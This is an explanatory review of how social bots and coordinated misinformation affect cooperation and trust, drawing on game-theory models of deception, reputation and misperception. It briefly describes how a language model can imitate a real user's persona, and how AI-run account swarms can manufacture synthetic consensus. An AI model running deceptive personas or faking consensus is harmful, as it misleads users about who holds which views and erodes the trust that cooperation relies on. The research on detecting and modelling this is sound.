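# How social bots and coordinated spreaders of misinformation affect cooperation and trust in online networks

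## What social bots, coordinated spreaders and cooperative norms are

Social bots are social media accounts that are run wholly or partly by software and interact with people by posting, replying, following, liking and reposting. They share platforms such as X, Facebook and Reddit with people who run fake accounts by hand and with ordinary users who sometimes pass on false stories in good faith. Researchers in computer science, economics and psychology study whether such accounts change whom people trust, what behavior they consider normal, and whether they help others even when doing so leaves them worse off. Most studies measure either how far falsehoods spread or how much people cooperate, but not both, so a finding about one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

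### Who or what runs an account

The simplest social bots follow fixed rules, such as reposting every message that carries a certain hashtag. These accounts have historically stood out for their high posting rates, regular activity, odd patterns of connection and repetitive wording, according to *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026).

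Little of that has to remain when a large language model, a program that generates fluent text in reply to a prompt, writes the posts. Trokhymovych and colleagues imitated real Reddit and Telegram users to get realistic material for training a detector. One model read up to ten of a user's old conversations and wrote a short description of the person. A search then found the five earlier threads most similar to the current one. Another model took the description, with or without those threads, and wrote a reply at the point where the real user had replied. Anyone who wanted to create a convincing fake participant could use the same method.

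People also run fake accounts. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) uses "sockpuppet" for a fake identity that is usually controlled by a person, and notes that coordinated, politically motivated sockpuppets are often called trolls. Its example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that allegedly housed hundreds of paid bloggers who posted under invented profiles. These accounts are not social bots, even if they are malicious, and *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) makes the same distinction.

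Cyborg accounts are hard to classify as either bot or human because software does part of the work and a person steps in when needed. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, define social bots as totally or partially automated accounts, which includes cyborgs. An evaluator who labels cyborgs as human will count a false alarm whenever a detector flags one, even if the two differ only in how they define a bot. Claims that bots produce about half of all web traffic also call for caution, because Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that these bots are mostly crawlers and similar programs, which index pages and don't interact with users.

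The remaining group is people who share a false story they believe to be true. They do not misrepresent who they are, and their friends may well trust them more than any other source.

### Automation, coordination and falsehood

"Bot", "campaign" and "fake news" describe separate properties, and an account or group can have any combination of them.

| Example | Automated | Coordinated | False content |
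|---|---|---|---|
| An account that posts weather warnings from an official feed | Yes | No | No |
| Activists who agree to post under one hashtag | No | Yes | No |
| A man who shares a false cure because he believes in it | No | No | Yes |
| A network of bots that reposts a true news story | Yes | Yes | No |
| A lone model-run persona that repeats a rumour | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paid staff who push an invented story from fake profiles | No | Yes | Yes |
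| A network of bots that pushes an invented story | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Many published definitions treat malice as part of what a bot is. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, object that the same technology is used for both good and bad ends. For example, one account in their data posted public health information about the coronavirus. They instead define a bot as an automated account that creates, distributes or collects content, or forms and dissolves relationships.

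The term "coordination" has caused at least as much confusion. Facebook introduced the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in 2018, and its 2019 definition made fake accounts central. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) describes a case outside that definition. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok organised to reserve places at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and not turn up, which left rows of empty seats. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not mislead Facebook's users. Conversely, a person with a single fake profile is inauthentic but uncoordinated, as *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) observes.

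Coordinated spreaders here are human or automated accounts that act together to push the same content while appearing independent. This apparent independence is harmful because a reader who sees fifty accounts agree will count fifty opinions when one operator is behind them all, even if the story is true.

Coordinated accounts are not necessarily autonomous. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, divide AI-assisted influence into levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, people use a model to write or translate posts. At the next, people direct a set of distinct synthetic personas. Higher still, software agents adjust messages and targets based on the response they get, with less supervision. The highest level, where the system revises its own intermediate goals, remains speculative.

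Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person sharing it, and disinformation is false information that someone spreads in order to deceive. People who believe a claim can spread it further, even if it started as disinformation.

### The social dilemma

In this field, a cooperator gives up something to benefit others, and a defector takes the benefit without giving anything up. A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone gains if all cooperate, but each person gains more by defecting.

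The two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ana and Ben can each pay 1 point to give the other 3. Ana's earnings are:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cooperates | 2 (reward) | −1 (sucker's payoff) |
| Ana defects | 3 (temptation) | 0 (punishment) |

Ana earns 1 point more by defecting, whatever Ben does. She gets 3 instead of 2 if he cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if he defects. Ben faces the same payoffs. If both defect, each gets 0, when each could have had 2 by cooperating. The same problem arises in any game where the temptation payoff (3 here) is higher than the reward (2), the reward is higher than the punishment (0), and the punishment is higher than the sucker's payoff (−1).

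The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Four people get 20 tokens each and can put any number into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every member, including the person who gave it. If all four give everything, the pot of 80 becomes 128 and each ends with 32. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. But if three give everything and one gives nothing, the pot of 60 becomes 96, the three contributors end with 24 each, and the defector, who also kept the original 20, ends with 44.

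### Conditional cooperation and cooperative norms

Given those payoffs, a purely selfish player in a single round should never give. Plenty of people still do, many of them on the condition that enough others give too. To identify these conditional cooperators, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked participants in a one-shot public goods game how much they would give at each level of giving by the others. They classified half of the participants as conditional cooperators and a third as free riders, the usual name for defectors in a group game.

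Conditional cooperators act on their beliefs about other people, and bots and false content can make those beliefs wrong. Gächter (2007) calls voluntary cooperation fragile because conditional cooperators stop cooperating when they encounter free riding, unless something such as punishment or communication keeps the group cooperating.

A cooperative norm is a shared expectation that people do cooperate and ought to, often backed by approval or punishment. Beliefs about what people do can differ from beliefs about what they approve of. For example, Ana may expect the others in her group to give 5 tokens but believe they think everyone ought to give 20. A flood of posts about cheats would mainly lower her estimate of what people do. Posts mocking contributors as fools would undermine her belief that people approve of giving, even if her estimate of actual giving stayed the same.

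Trust here means being willing to rely on someone who could take advantage. The trust gain is the extra trust a person earns by following a norm instead of breaking it. If observers rate someone who follows the norm at 5 on a seven-point trust scale and someone who breaks it at 3, the trust gain is 2. If the trust gain shrinks, people have less reason to follow the norm to protect their reputation.

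### Routes from fake accounts to lost cooperation

There are at least five ways social bots or spreaders of misinformation could change how much people cooperate. They require different kinds of evidence, and several can occur without bots.

False beliefs about who cooperates affect cooperation most directly. People choose whom to deal with and which communities to join, and wrong information can steer them towards defectors or away from cooperators. It can also make them stop cooperating in the groups they already belong to. A conditional cooperator who wrongly believes that the rest of the group gave nothing will give less, just as if the belief were true.

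Much cooperation among strangers depends on indirect reciprocity, which means helping people who have a reputation for helping others. False praise and smears make reputation an unreliable guide to whom to help. Forged praise lets a defector get help he has not earned, and a smear can stop others from helping a cooperator.

Coordinated accounts can also give people a false picture of the majority. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how accounts run by AI models could seed one narrative in many separate communities and add likes to it, producing what the paper calls synthetic consensus. The paper is about political opinion, but it is reasonable to infer that synthetic consensus could also affect cooperation, since a conditional cooperator's decision depends on what most people seem to do or approve of.

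Bots can also behave badly without saying anything false. Suppose one of the four players in the public goods game is a bot that always gives nothing. Modellers call a player whose behaviour never changes a committed agent, or zealot. The three people each give 20 in the first round, and after that each gives the average of what the other three members gave in the previous round. In round two each person gives 13.3, the average of two gifts of 20 and one of zero. Their gifts then fall to 8.9, 5.9 and, in round five, 4.0. Real people match each other less exactly, so this example illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast. The same matching could help the group if the bot always gave.

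Suspicion that others are bots may do harm on its own. The 2025 paper by Schroeder and colleagues raises the possibility that users will mistake real people for bots, that people will use false accusations as a weapon, and that some operators will welcome exposure because it spreads doubt. Someone who thinks a stranger asking for help is probably a bot has a reason not to help, even if no bots are present.

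### Three orders of effect

*Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem differently. It gives a three-layer explanation of why groups that include machines have different outcomes from groups made up only of people, and the four-person game illustrates each layer.

First-order effects arise because machines act differently from people. For example, three people who don't know that the fourth player is a bot go on giving 20 tokens each, but each earns 24 instead of 32 because the bot gives nothing.

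Second-order effects arise because people treat machines differently from other people, and because machines interact with each other. For example, if a group learns that its fourth player is software, some members may feel no duty to share with it.

Third-order effects are changes in how people treat one another. If people are told that one member of their group is a bot but not which one, each may cooperate less with everyone. Suspicion alone can cause this, and so can dealing with a machine or watching machines deal with each other.

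The scheme shows why disclosure matters so much in this research. A covert bot, which hides what it is, can produce a first-order effect while people suspect nothing. With an overt bot, which declares itself, people's attitudes to machines also matter. The categories can overlap. When hidden defection gradually reduces a conditional cooperator's giving, her rule stays the same but her conduct towards the other people changes, which could count as a first-order or a third-order effect. The scheme is also of little use for analysing falsehood as such, because a lie about who cooperates can mislead in the same way whether a bot or a neighbour tells it. Tsvetkova and colleagues deliberately leave cyborgs and coordinated bot networks out of their review.

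### What each kind of evidence can measure

Researchers use mathematical models and simulations to work out what would happen if people followed specified rules of behavior. Many are evolutionary game models, in which players copy or reproduce the strategies that earn more. Models and simulations can track cooperation and false information together exactly over thousands of rounds, but only in an invented population.

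Experiments with hidden artificial players put real people in the dilemma. The experimenter knows which players are software and can compare groups with and without them, and so can attribute a difference in contributions to their presence. However, the setting is small, short and artificial. Separating the three orders of effect takes further comparisons, and Tsvetkova and colleagues call for experiments that compare mixed groups with human-only and machine-only ones, and known bots with covert ones. Surveys can add what people believe about bots and how much they say they trust others, but stated trust is not a measure of what they would pay.

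Experiments with false content or fake endorsement can measure changes in belief, trust or willingness to share a post. They provide evidence about cooperation only if participants must also choose whether to give something up.

Observational studies of real platforms cover actual accounts at full scale and suit questions about reach and spread. It is much harder to see in these studies when users give something up to help each other. Researchers must also infer which accounts are automated, and Cresci and colleagues argue that no dataset can represent all social bots, because nobody knows how many undetected networks exist or what they look like.

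## Models in which false information misleads people about where cooperators are

People who want to deal with cooperators have to find them first, and false information can send them to the wrong place. Meng, Broom and Li (2023) modelled this in *Impact of misinformation in the evolution of collective cooperation on networks*. In their simulations, false information usually lowered the share of cooperators, but raised it slightly when the payoff from defecting was only a little higher than from cooperating. Other models, in which people misjudge how many others cooperate or how much they will lose by defecting, can produce the opposite result. All of these models measure cooperation, but none tracks how a falsehood spreads from person to person.

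### A grid with a false area

The players live on a lattice, a regular grid that wraps round at its edges so that every site has the same number of neighbouring sites, k. Each site is empty or holds one player. Half the players start as cooperators and half as defectors.

Meng and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma with a reward of R = 1, a punishment payoff of P = 0.1, a sucker's payoff of S = 0 and a temptation of T = b, where b varies between 1 and 2. A higher b makes the dilemma stronger.

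In each round, every player plays against all her neighbours and adds up her payoffs. One randomly chosen player then works out what her current strategy would earn at each empty site within range, and moves to the best one if she would earn more there than she does now. After that, if her best-paid neighbour earns more than she does, she copies that neighbour's strategy.

False information affects only the decision to move. In one fixed area of the grid, every defector looks like a cooperator to anyone considering an empty site there, but players who move in see their neighbours' real strategies when they decide whether to copy them. Suppose that k = 4 and b = 1.2, and that all four neighbours of an empty site in this area are defectors. A defector who moved there would earn 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 but expects 4 × 1.2 = 4.8. A cooperator would earn nothing but expects 4. An online equivalent might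 be a trading forum where fake reviews make every seller look honest.

### Why a cluster of cooperators holds or breaks

A cooperator surrounded by defectors earns nothing, so cooperation on a grid survives in clusters, where cooperators mostly interact with each other. A cluster's survival depends on what happens at its edge.

A cooperator at the edge of a cluster can have one neighbour who is a cooperator deep inside the cluster and another who is a defector just outside it. The inside cooperator earns kR because all of its own neighbours cooperate. If the defector earns more than that, the edge cooperator will copy the defector and the cluster will start to shrink.

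Let n be the number of the defector's neighbours who cooperate, and suppose the other k − n defect. He earns b from each cooperator and P from each defector, so the cluster holds if

nb + (k − n)P < kR.

No cluster can withstand a defector whose neighbours all cooperate, because he earns kb and b is greater than 1. The most dangerous defector that a cluster could survive therefore has k − 1 cooperating neighbours. Putting n = k − 1 into the condition gives (k − 1)b + P < kR, and dividing by k − 1 gives the threshold:

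b* = (kR − P) / (k − 1).

With R = 1 and P = 0.1, b* is 1.45 for three neighbours, 1.30 for four and 1.18 for six.

On the four-neighbour grid with b = 1.2, a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 3 × 1.2 + 0.1 = 3.7. The cooperator inside the cluster earns 4, so the cluster holds. If b rises to 1.4, the same defector earns 4.3 and the cluster fails. The cluster could still survive a defector with only two cooperating neighbours, who would earn 3.0.

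The formula for b* depends only on the payoffs and the number of neighbours, but false information still matters because it changes where the defectors go.

### What false information does to the clusters

Below the threshold, the false area can remove defectors from the edges of clusters. With b = 1.2 and accurate information, the defector who earns 3.7 doesn't copy the cooperators next to him, who earn at most 3 because he gives them nothing. He would earn more at only a few other sites, so he has little reason to move.

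When the false area is added, the defector sees an empty site that seems to offer a payoff of 4.8. He moves there and earns 0.4, because all his new neighbours are defectors. He moves again and eventually lands beside a cooperator who earns more than he does, so he copies her and becomes a cooperator.

This reshuffling eventually ends. Once the false area has no empty sites with four occupied neighbours, the most a site there can appear to offer a defector is 3 × 1.2 = 3.6. A defector who already earns 3.7 therefore stays in place, and stable clusters can form. Meng and colleagues found slightly more cooperation than with accurate information, both on the whole grid and inside the false area.

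Above the threshold, players never stop moving. With b = 1.4, a cluster can last only if the defectors at its edge have no more than two cooperating neighbours each, which earns them at most 3.0. A false-area site with three occupied neighbours seems to offer 4.2. Because there are many such sites, players keep moving to them and stable clusters don't form. The false area fills with players looking for cooperators who aren't there, and overall cooperation is generally lower than with accurate information.

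Denser ties make this worse because they lower the threshold. With these payoffs, b* equals 1 + 0.9/(k − 1), so the range of b in which false information can help narrows as k grows. Meng and colleagues tested up to six neighbours, but people online often have far more contacts. Extrapolating the formula to someone with 50 contacts would put the threshold at about 1.02, so the range would almost disappear.

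Meng and colleagues varied population density, meaning the share of sites that are occupied rather than the number of ties per person, from 0.2 to 0.8. With accurate information and a strong dilemma, crowding sharply reduced cooperation because players had few empty sites to move to and stayed put while defection spread through the clusters. With false information, crowding made much less difference, and mobile players filled the false area at every density.

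Meng and colleagues also ran the model on random regular networks, where everyone still has k neighbours but the links are random instead of following a grid. False information again generally lowered cooperation, and a mathematical approximation agreed with the simulations. However, at high population densities and in strong dilemmas, cooperation under false information was slightly higher than the grid results would suggest. They explain that any two places on a random network are only a few steps apart, so a player can leave the false area in a single move and join cooperators elsewhere. Online networks also tend to have short paths between people, so the grid results may overstate the harm from false information where leaving a bad community is easy.

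They then reversed the error, so that cooperators in the affected area looked like defectors. This is closer to a smear campaign against an honest community. It reduced cooperation further, but for a different reason. A site surrounded by four cooperators is worth 4 to another cooperator but now appears to be worth nothing, so people stay away and clusters don't form there.

The last variation replaced the prisoner's dilemma with a Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator (R is greater than T). Clusters are much easier to maintain in this game, but false information still reduced cooperation when the advantage of cooperating was small, by making it harder for clusters to form.

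### How far the result carries over to bots

Meng and colleagues cited social bots as a reason for studying the problem in the abstract of their April 2023 preprint, but the published abstract doesn't mention them. Neither version models bots or any other spreader, and the false area is present from the start. No player gains or loses payoff by deceiving others, unlike the deceivers in some of the models in the next section. The simulations therefore can't show whether ten fake accounts do more harm than one, or what removing them would achieve.

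A bigger problem is that players never learn from experience. A player who has moved into the false area fifty times and found defectors each time will still believe what she sees the next time. Real users would start to distrust a forum like that, or leave it. Learning would presumably slow the endless moving above the threshold and so reduce the harm, but it would also reduce the small benefit below the threshold, which depends on the false information misleading defectors too.

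It is partly reasonable to assume that people copy each other based on true information, since they usually know more about people they have dealt with than about strangers. But this assumption rules out fake success stories, which are an obvious thing for coordinated accounts to post. In the four-neighbour example with b = 1.2, the cluster holds because the edge cooperator can see that the defector earns 3.7 and the inside cooperator earns 4. If false posts made the defector's earnings look like 4.3, the edge cooperator would copy the defector and the cluster would break, even though b is below the threshold.

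In *Oscillatory cooperation prevalence emerges from misperception* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), players make errors when copying others because some of their information is old, though nobody lies. Players have fixed positions on a square grid and remember each neighbour's recent payoffs, but new payoff information reaches them only some of the time. With a memory of 100 entries, b = 1.2 and complete information, more than 80% of players cooperated. When each update had a 20% chance of arriving, cooperation rose and fell in irregular cycles and was slightly lower on average.

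The cycles arise because remembered payoffs lag behind current ones. A defector who exploits a cluster of cooperators does well, but his neighbours are slow to find out, so the cluster has time to grow. Later, when defectors are mostly interacting with each other and earning little, their neighbours still remember the good payoffs and keep copying the defectors. If false information about earnings had similar effects, it might be a mistake to look for a single stable level of cooperation.

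Clustering may also support cooperation less well among real people than in the model. Zhang and colleagues note that experiments with people have generally not confirmed the theoretical prediction that fixed neighbours support cooperation. Meng's players differ in that they can move, but they rely on the same process of clustering and copying. Experiments on choosing partners, discussed later, are a better guide to what people do when they can leave.

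Meng and colleagues acknowledge that whether misinformation helps or hinders cooperation "generally depends on how one operationalises misinformation". Results from models that place the false belief elsewhere support this.

### Misjudging how many people cooperate

In *Biased perceptions explain collective action deadlocks*, Santos, Levin and Vasconcelos (2021) studied people who misjudge how common cooperation is. Their model has no geography. Players meet in random groups of 11 and decide whether to contribute to a public good. Contributing costs 1. If enough members contribute, everyone gets a benefit of 10 plus an enlarged share of the contributions. In the main version of the game, once the group has passed this threshold, contributing also leaves a player better off than defecting, so both full cooperation and full defection can persist.

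When individuals judge the share of cooperators accurately, the population has a tipping point. Cooperation tends to spread to everyone if the share starts above that point and to die out if it starts below. Santos and colleagues let cooperators and defectors misjudge the share independently, which gives four kinds of bias.

| Bias | Cooperators' estimate of cooperation | Defectors' estimate of cooperation | Effect in the main version of the game |
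|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | Too high | Too high | Full cooperation is easier to reach |
| Under-trust | Too low | Too low | Full cooperation is harder to reach |
| False uniqueness | Too low | Too high | Cooperators and defectors coexist, often with too few contributors |
| False consensus | Too high | Too low | Over a range of starting points, nobody wants to change |

Suppose a group needs eight contributors and has six. If everyone thinks there are nine, contributing looks worthwhile, and the mistake can bring in the two missing contributors. Under-trust can make a group with enough willing contributors fail, because each of them thinks the rest won't help.

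False uniqueness, the belief that one's own choice is rarer than it is, keeps people switching between cooperating and defecting. Cooperators give up because they think they are alone, while defectors start contributing because they think the threshold is within reach. False consensus, the belief that one's own choice is more common than it is, encourages both groups to keep doing what they already do, so a population can get stuck below the level of cooperation that would benefit everyone.

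The type of bias also changed how well fining defectors worked in Santos and colleagues' model. Populations with false consensus needed smaller fines than those with false uniqueness to reach the same rate of group success, and fines were largely ineffective against strong under-trust. If fake accounts had convinced a community that hardly anyone cooperates, correcting that belief would help more than punishing defectors under this model.

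Over-trust isn't always helpful. Santos and colleagues also modeled a case where individuals no longer gain by contributing once the group has passed the threshold. In that case, people who overestimate cooperation may stop contributing because they think others have already done enough.

Overestimating cooperation helps in the main version of this game, while making defectors look like cooperators usually does harm in Meng's, partly because the games differ. In a threshold game, someone who expects enough others to contribute has a reason to join them. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same expectation gives a defector no reason to change and only makes him expect to exploit more people.

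The game can't be the whole explanation, though, because false information also reduced cooperation in Meng's Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. The more important difference is that Santos's players use their beliefs to decide whether to cooperate, while Meng's use theirs to decide where to go, and then copy whoever is doing best. Conditional cooperators are closer to Santos's players, so for them, many posts about cheats are probably more harmful than false praise, at least until they discover that the praise was false.

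Santos and colleagues cite research in China, the United States and Germany as a reason to take under-trust seriously. In that research, both the public and political elites underestimated how many others held pro-climate views. But like Meng and colleagues, they don't model where the bias comes from or how it changes, and their players have no social network. They also assume that people can at least tell whether cooperation is rising or falling, which a sudden burst of fake posts might prevent.

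A false belief about punishment can also help cooperation get started. Anagnou, Salge and Lewis (2025), in *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem*, modelled a group of 20 in which some members contribute to a shared resource, some free-ride, and some contribute and monitor the free riders. Contributing reduces a member's payoff by 1. Each monitor makes five checks, and free riders lose 1 each time they are caught, so the expected penalty for free-riding is 5 times the share of monitors in the group.

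With those numbers, contributing beats free-riding only with at least five monitors. If people overestimate the expected cost by half, three monitors are enough, but if they underestimate it by a quarter, six are needed. Anagnou and colleagues found that random errors could also reduce the number of cooperators needed, even when the errors cancelled out across the group. A rumour that cheats always get caught could therefore help enforcement to start, while a rumour that nobody checks could prevent it.

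### Misinformation games

*Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games* (Varsos, Papamichail and colleagues, 2024) gives a general way to describe such cases. A misinformation game has one real payoff table and a separate, possibly wrong, table for each player. Each player chooses a strategy from an equilibrium of their own table, which is a set of choices where no player would gain by changing only their own. The real table determines what everyone gets.

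The players don't suspect that their tables are wrong. *Noisy Games* (Varsos, Flouris and Bitsaki, 2023) emphasises that this distinguishes them from people who know they are uncertain. Misinformed players therefore take none of the precautions available to someone who thinks a message might be false.

The price of misinformation measures how much the group loses. It is the highest total payoff the group could get, divided by the lowest total it might end up with when each player follows his own table. A price of 1 means the group does as well as possible. The price of anarchy divides the same highest total by the total in the worst equilibrium of the real game, when everyone knows the real payoffs. If the price of misinformation is lower than the price of anarchy, false beliefs have raised the worst-case total.

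Ana and Ben's prisoner's dilemma can show how that happens. This time each starts with 2 points, so they end with 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, that person ends with 1 and the other with 5. Suppose they might believe, rightly or wrongly, that anyone who defects is fined 1.5 points.

| Is there really a fine? | What they believe | What they do | Ana's and Ben's points | Price |
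|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Both know there is no fine | Both defect | 2 and 2 | Anarchy: 8/4 = 2 |
| No | Both believe in the fine | Both cooperate | 4 and 4 | Misinformation: 8/8 = 1 |
| No | Only Ana believes in the fine | Ana cooperates, Ben defects | 1 and 5 | Misinformation: 8/6 = 1.33 |
| Yes | Both know about the fine | Both cooperate | 4 and 4 | Anarchy: 8/8 = 1 |
| Yes | Both believe there is no fine | Both defect | 0.5 and 0.5 | Misinformation: 8/1 = 8 |

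The imaginary fine makes cooperating look better whatever the other person does. If Ben cooperates, Ana expects 4 from cooperating and 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 from defecting. If he defects, she expects 1 from cooperating and 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 from defecting. Ben reasons the same way, so both cooperate, and their total is 8 instead of the 4 they would get without the false belief.

The third row shows a serious weakness in the measure. When only Ana believes in the fine, the price of misinformation falls from 2 to 1.33, which counts as an improvement. But Ana ends with 1 point instead of the 2 she would have had if she knew the truth, and Ben gets the gain. A defector who spreads a false belief among cooperators could therefore lower the price of misinformation while making those cooperators worse off. Studies of deception that use the measure need to consider who gets the points as well as the total.

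Varsos and colleagues also model repeated play. After each round, everyone sees the payoffs and corrects the matching entry in their tables. If Ana and Ben both believe in the imaginary fine, they cooperate and get the 4 points they expected. They keep believing in the fine because neither of them ever defects and finds out that it doesn't exist.

When only Ana believes in the fine, she sees Ben defect and collect the full 5 points. A real person would probably conclude that the fine doesn't exist. In the model, she corrects only the entry for what just happened and still expects a fine if she defects herself, so she keeps cooperating. The model therefore allows more learning than Meng's, but it probably still makes false beliefs last too long.

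A planner could use false beliefs deliberately. In *Coordination Mechanisms with Misinformation*, Varsos, Fasoulakis and colleagues (2022) studied congestion games, in which travellers choose between parallel routes that get slower as more people use them. By giving travellers false information about the delays, the planner can spread them across the routes better than they would on their own, and the price of misinformation falls below the price of anarchy. The planner in this model picks the lie that is best for the travellers as a group, whereas people who run networks of fake accounts usually have other aims. The same framework also allows for lies that make everyone worse off.

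## Models in which deceivers falsify memories and reputations

Unlike in Meng's migration model, liars in most of the models below benefit from lying, and some models also penalize them for it, so their numbers can grow or shrink. Nearly all of these models measure cooperation. Lying spreads in them as more players take it up, but no particular false story passes from person to person.

### A population without names

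In *Information-theoretic models of deception*, Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018) simulated 50 players who meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5.

Each player remembers the last three moves that opponents made against her, but not who made them. The starting population has only cooperative strategies, such as tit for tat, which copies the last remembered move, and tit for two tats, which defects only after two remembered defections in a row. Mutation later introduces players who always defect, and it can also introduce players who deceive.

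In each generation, the program removes the two players with the lowest total scores. It then picks one parent with a probability that rises with score and another at random, and their two offspring replace the removed players. Offspring inherit a strategy and a habit of deceiving or not.

Kopp and colleagues tested two ways for a deceiver to change his opponent's memory just before they play. Degradation replaces all three remembered moves with random ones, much as many contradictory posts might leave a reader unsure how people behave. Corruption turns every remembered defection into cooperation. Each deception lowers the deceiver's payoff by a fixed amount, even if it doesn't affect what his opponent does.

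Suppose Ana plays tit for tat and her last opponent defected. She now meets Ben, who always defects. If Ben doesn't deceive her, both defect and get 1 point each. If he gives up 0.5 points to falsify her memory, she remembers cooperation and so cooperates. Ben gets 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 and Ana gets 0. If he gives up the same amount to randomise her memory, she cooperates half the time, and he averages 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

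Ben would waste his 0.5 points if Ana's last opponent had cooperated, because she would have cooperated anyway. Randomising would hurt him even if it used no points, since it would make her defect half the time.

Let p be the share of tit-for-tat players whose last opponent defected. Against tit-for-tat players, a plain defector averages 5 − 4p, a falsifier gets 5 minus the cost, and a randomiser averages 3 minus the cost. Falsifying therefore beats plain defection when 4p is greater than the cost. Randomising beats it only when 4p − 2 is greater than the cost, which requires more than half of these players to have just met a defector. The simulation also includes other strategies, but this probably explains much of the difference between the two deceptions.

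Falsifying Ana's memory makes her more cooperative in that round, but it reduces cooperation later, when the program removes players like her because their scores are low.

### What happened at different costs

Kopp and colleagues ran each setting 30 times for about 5,000 generations.

| | Randomising memories | Falsifying memories |
|---|---|---|
| Deception is free | Cooperation collapses after just over 2,600 generations | Cooperation collapses after just over 500 generations |
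| Deception has a cost | Cooperators and defectors settle into a noisy mix | Usually a similar mix, with more defectors over a wider range of costs |
| Cost above which deceivers can't keep a foothold | About 0.2 | About 0.9 |

Each generation replaces only two of the 50 players, so 500 generations amount to 20 turnovers of the population. The model does not specify how long a generation lasts in real time.

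When the cost of falsifying was below the threshold, falsifiers came in waves. After each wave, defectors stayed common for many generations. Cooperators eventually recovered, and then falsifiers appeared again. If real communities behaved like this, removing a network of bots would not restore cooperation straight away.

### Defectors who leave the lying to others

When deceivers had to give up some of their payoff to deceive, they usually became rare, and defectors who didn't deceive took over much of the population. These defectors benefit from the deception without giving up any payoff for it.

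Suppose Ana plays tit for two tats and remembers three defections. A falsifier changes them to three cooperations, so she cooperates and he defects. Her memory now holds two false cooperations followed by one real defection, which isn't enough to make her defect. If she meets an ordinary defector next, she cooperates again, and he gets 5 points without spending any to falsify her memory, as the falsifier did.

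Kopp and colleagues conclude that raising the cost of deception would limit the damage. They suggest penalties, or teaching people to recognise deception so that deceivers need more elaborate methods. The simulation tests only part of this idea, because raising the cost of a deception in it does not make the deception more effective.

### How closely the simulation resembles social media

Kopp and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they say that their simulation accurately captures how populations respond to "fake news". They chose 50 players partly because this is of the same order as Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain, and partly to limit computing time, since the simulations already took 14 days.

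Putting the players on a network could change the results, though a larger population might not change them much. The simulation pairs players at random, so cooperators can't form the clusters that protect them on Meng's grid. Players also can't block someone who has cheated them, recognise a deceiver they have met before, or notice that someone has altered their memory. People who deal with named accounts can do some of these things, so the simulation probably overstates the harm in a community where members know each other. It may understate the harm from a well-funded bot network, whose operator can keep it running even if it scores badly.

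The comparison with epidemics is even weaker. Kopp and colleagues fitted equations like those for the spread of a disease to the rise and fall of strategies in the falsifying experiment. They took the close fit as a sign that the simulation matches the way messages spread on social media. But they fitted the equations to the simulation's output, not to data from a platform, and equations of this kind would fit many processes in which something spreads and then declines.

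One of their measures of quality was that the estimated shares of the population had a constant total, to four decimal places. This is a weak test because the shares of a fixed population always add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero, and a least-squares fit to such changes preserves the total automatically.

The simulation shows that deception that takes few resources can undermine cooperation even when few players deceive at any one time, but it isn't evidence about how far or fast false stories travel.

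### Deceivers in a public goods game

Real communities often punish cheats, but Kopp's players can only do so by defecting against whoever comes next. In *The evolution of deception*, Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) ask whether punishment still works when some cheats pretend to contribute. They treat shared knowledge as the public good. Contributors share true information, defectors share none, and deceivers share false information while passing for contributors.

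The population has 100 players, and random groups of five play each game. Each contributor puts in 1 point, and the game multiplies contributions by three. Players can also stay out and take a fixed 0.3 points. From time to time a player compares strategies and may copy one that earns more.

Sarkadi and colleagues included several kinds of enforcer, all of whom also contribute. Peer-punishers pay for each defector they punish, while pool-punishers pay a fixed amount in advance, like a tax for a police force. Neither can catch deceivers. Interrogators look for deceivers but ignore open defectors. Two hybrid types look for deceivers and also punish defectors, one through peer punishment and the other through pool punishment.

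A deceiver's cost has two parts:

cost = (people to convince) × (1 − trust) × (1 − skill) + (interrogators) × (1 − skill) × (penalty).

Trust is the share of the population that isn't openly defecting. Skill measures how well deceivers communicate, from 0 to 1. The model scales the total down because each game includes only four other players.

The formula shows why deceivers can invade a community that has dealt with open cheating. Suppose a newcomer joins 99 peer-punishers, with the paper's values of 0.5 for skill and 0.8 for the penalty. He loses 1 point if he contributes and 2.8 points in punishment if he defects openly. He loses nothing if he deceives, because no one interrogates and, with no open defectors, trust is complete. If the other 99 are peer-hybrids, who also interrogate, he loses 1.6 points by deceiving, so he loses least by contributing.

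McNally and Jackson (2013) reached a related result with a simpler model in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*. Conditional cooperators reward people who seem cooperative, so a convincing cheat can gain more as conditional cooperators become more common.

The simulations by Sarkadi and colleagues began with everyone defecting and ran for 100,000 games. The table gives average shares when players always copy the better strategy. The remaining players stayed out of the game.

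| Enforcers available | Deceivers allowed? | Contributors, including enforcers | Defectors and deceivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-punishers and pool-punishers | No | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| Peer-punishers and pool-punishers | Yes | 20% | 62% |
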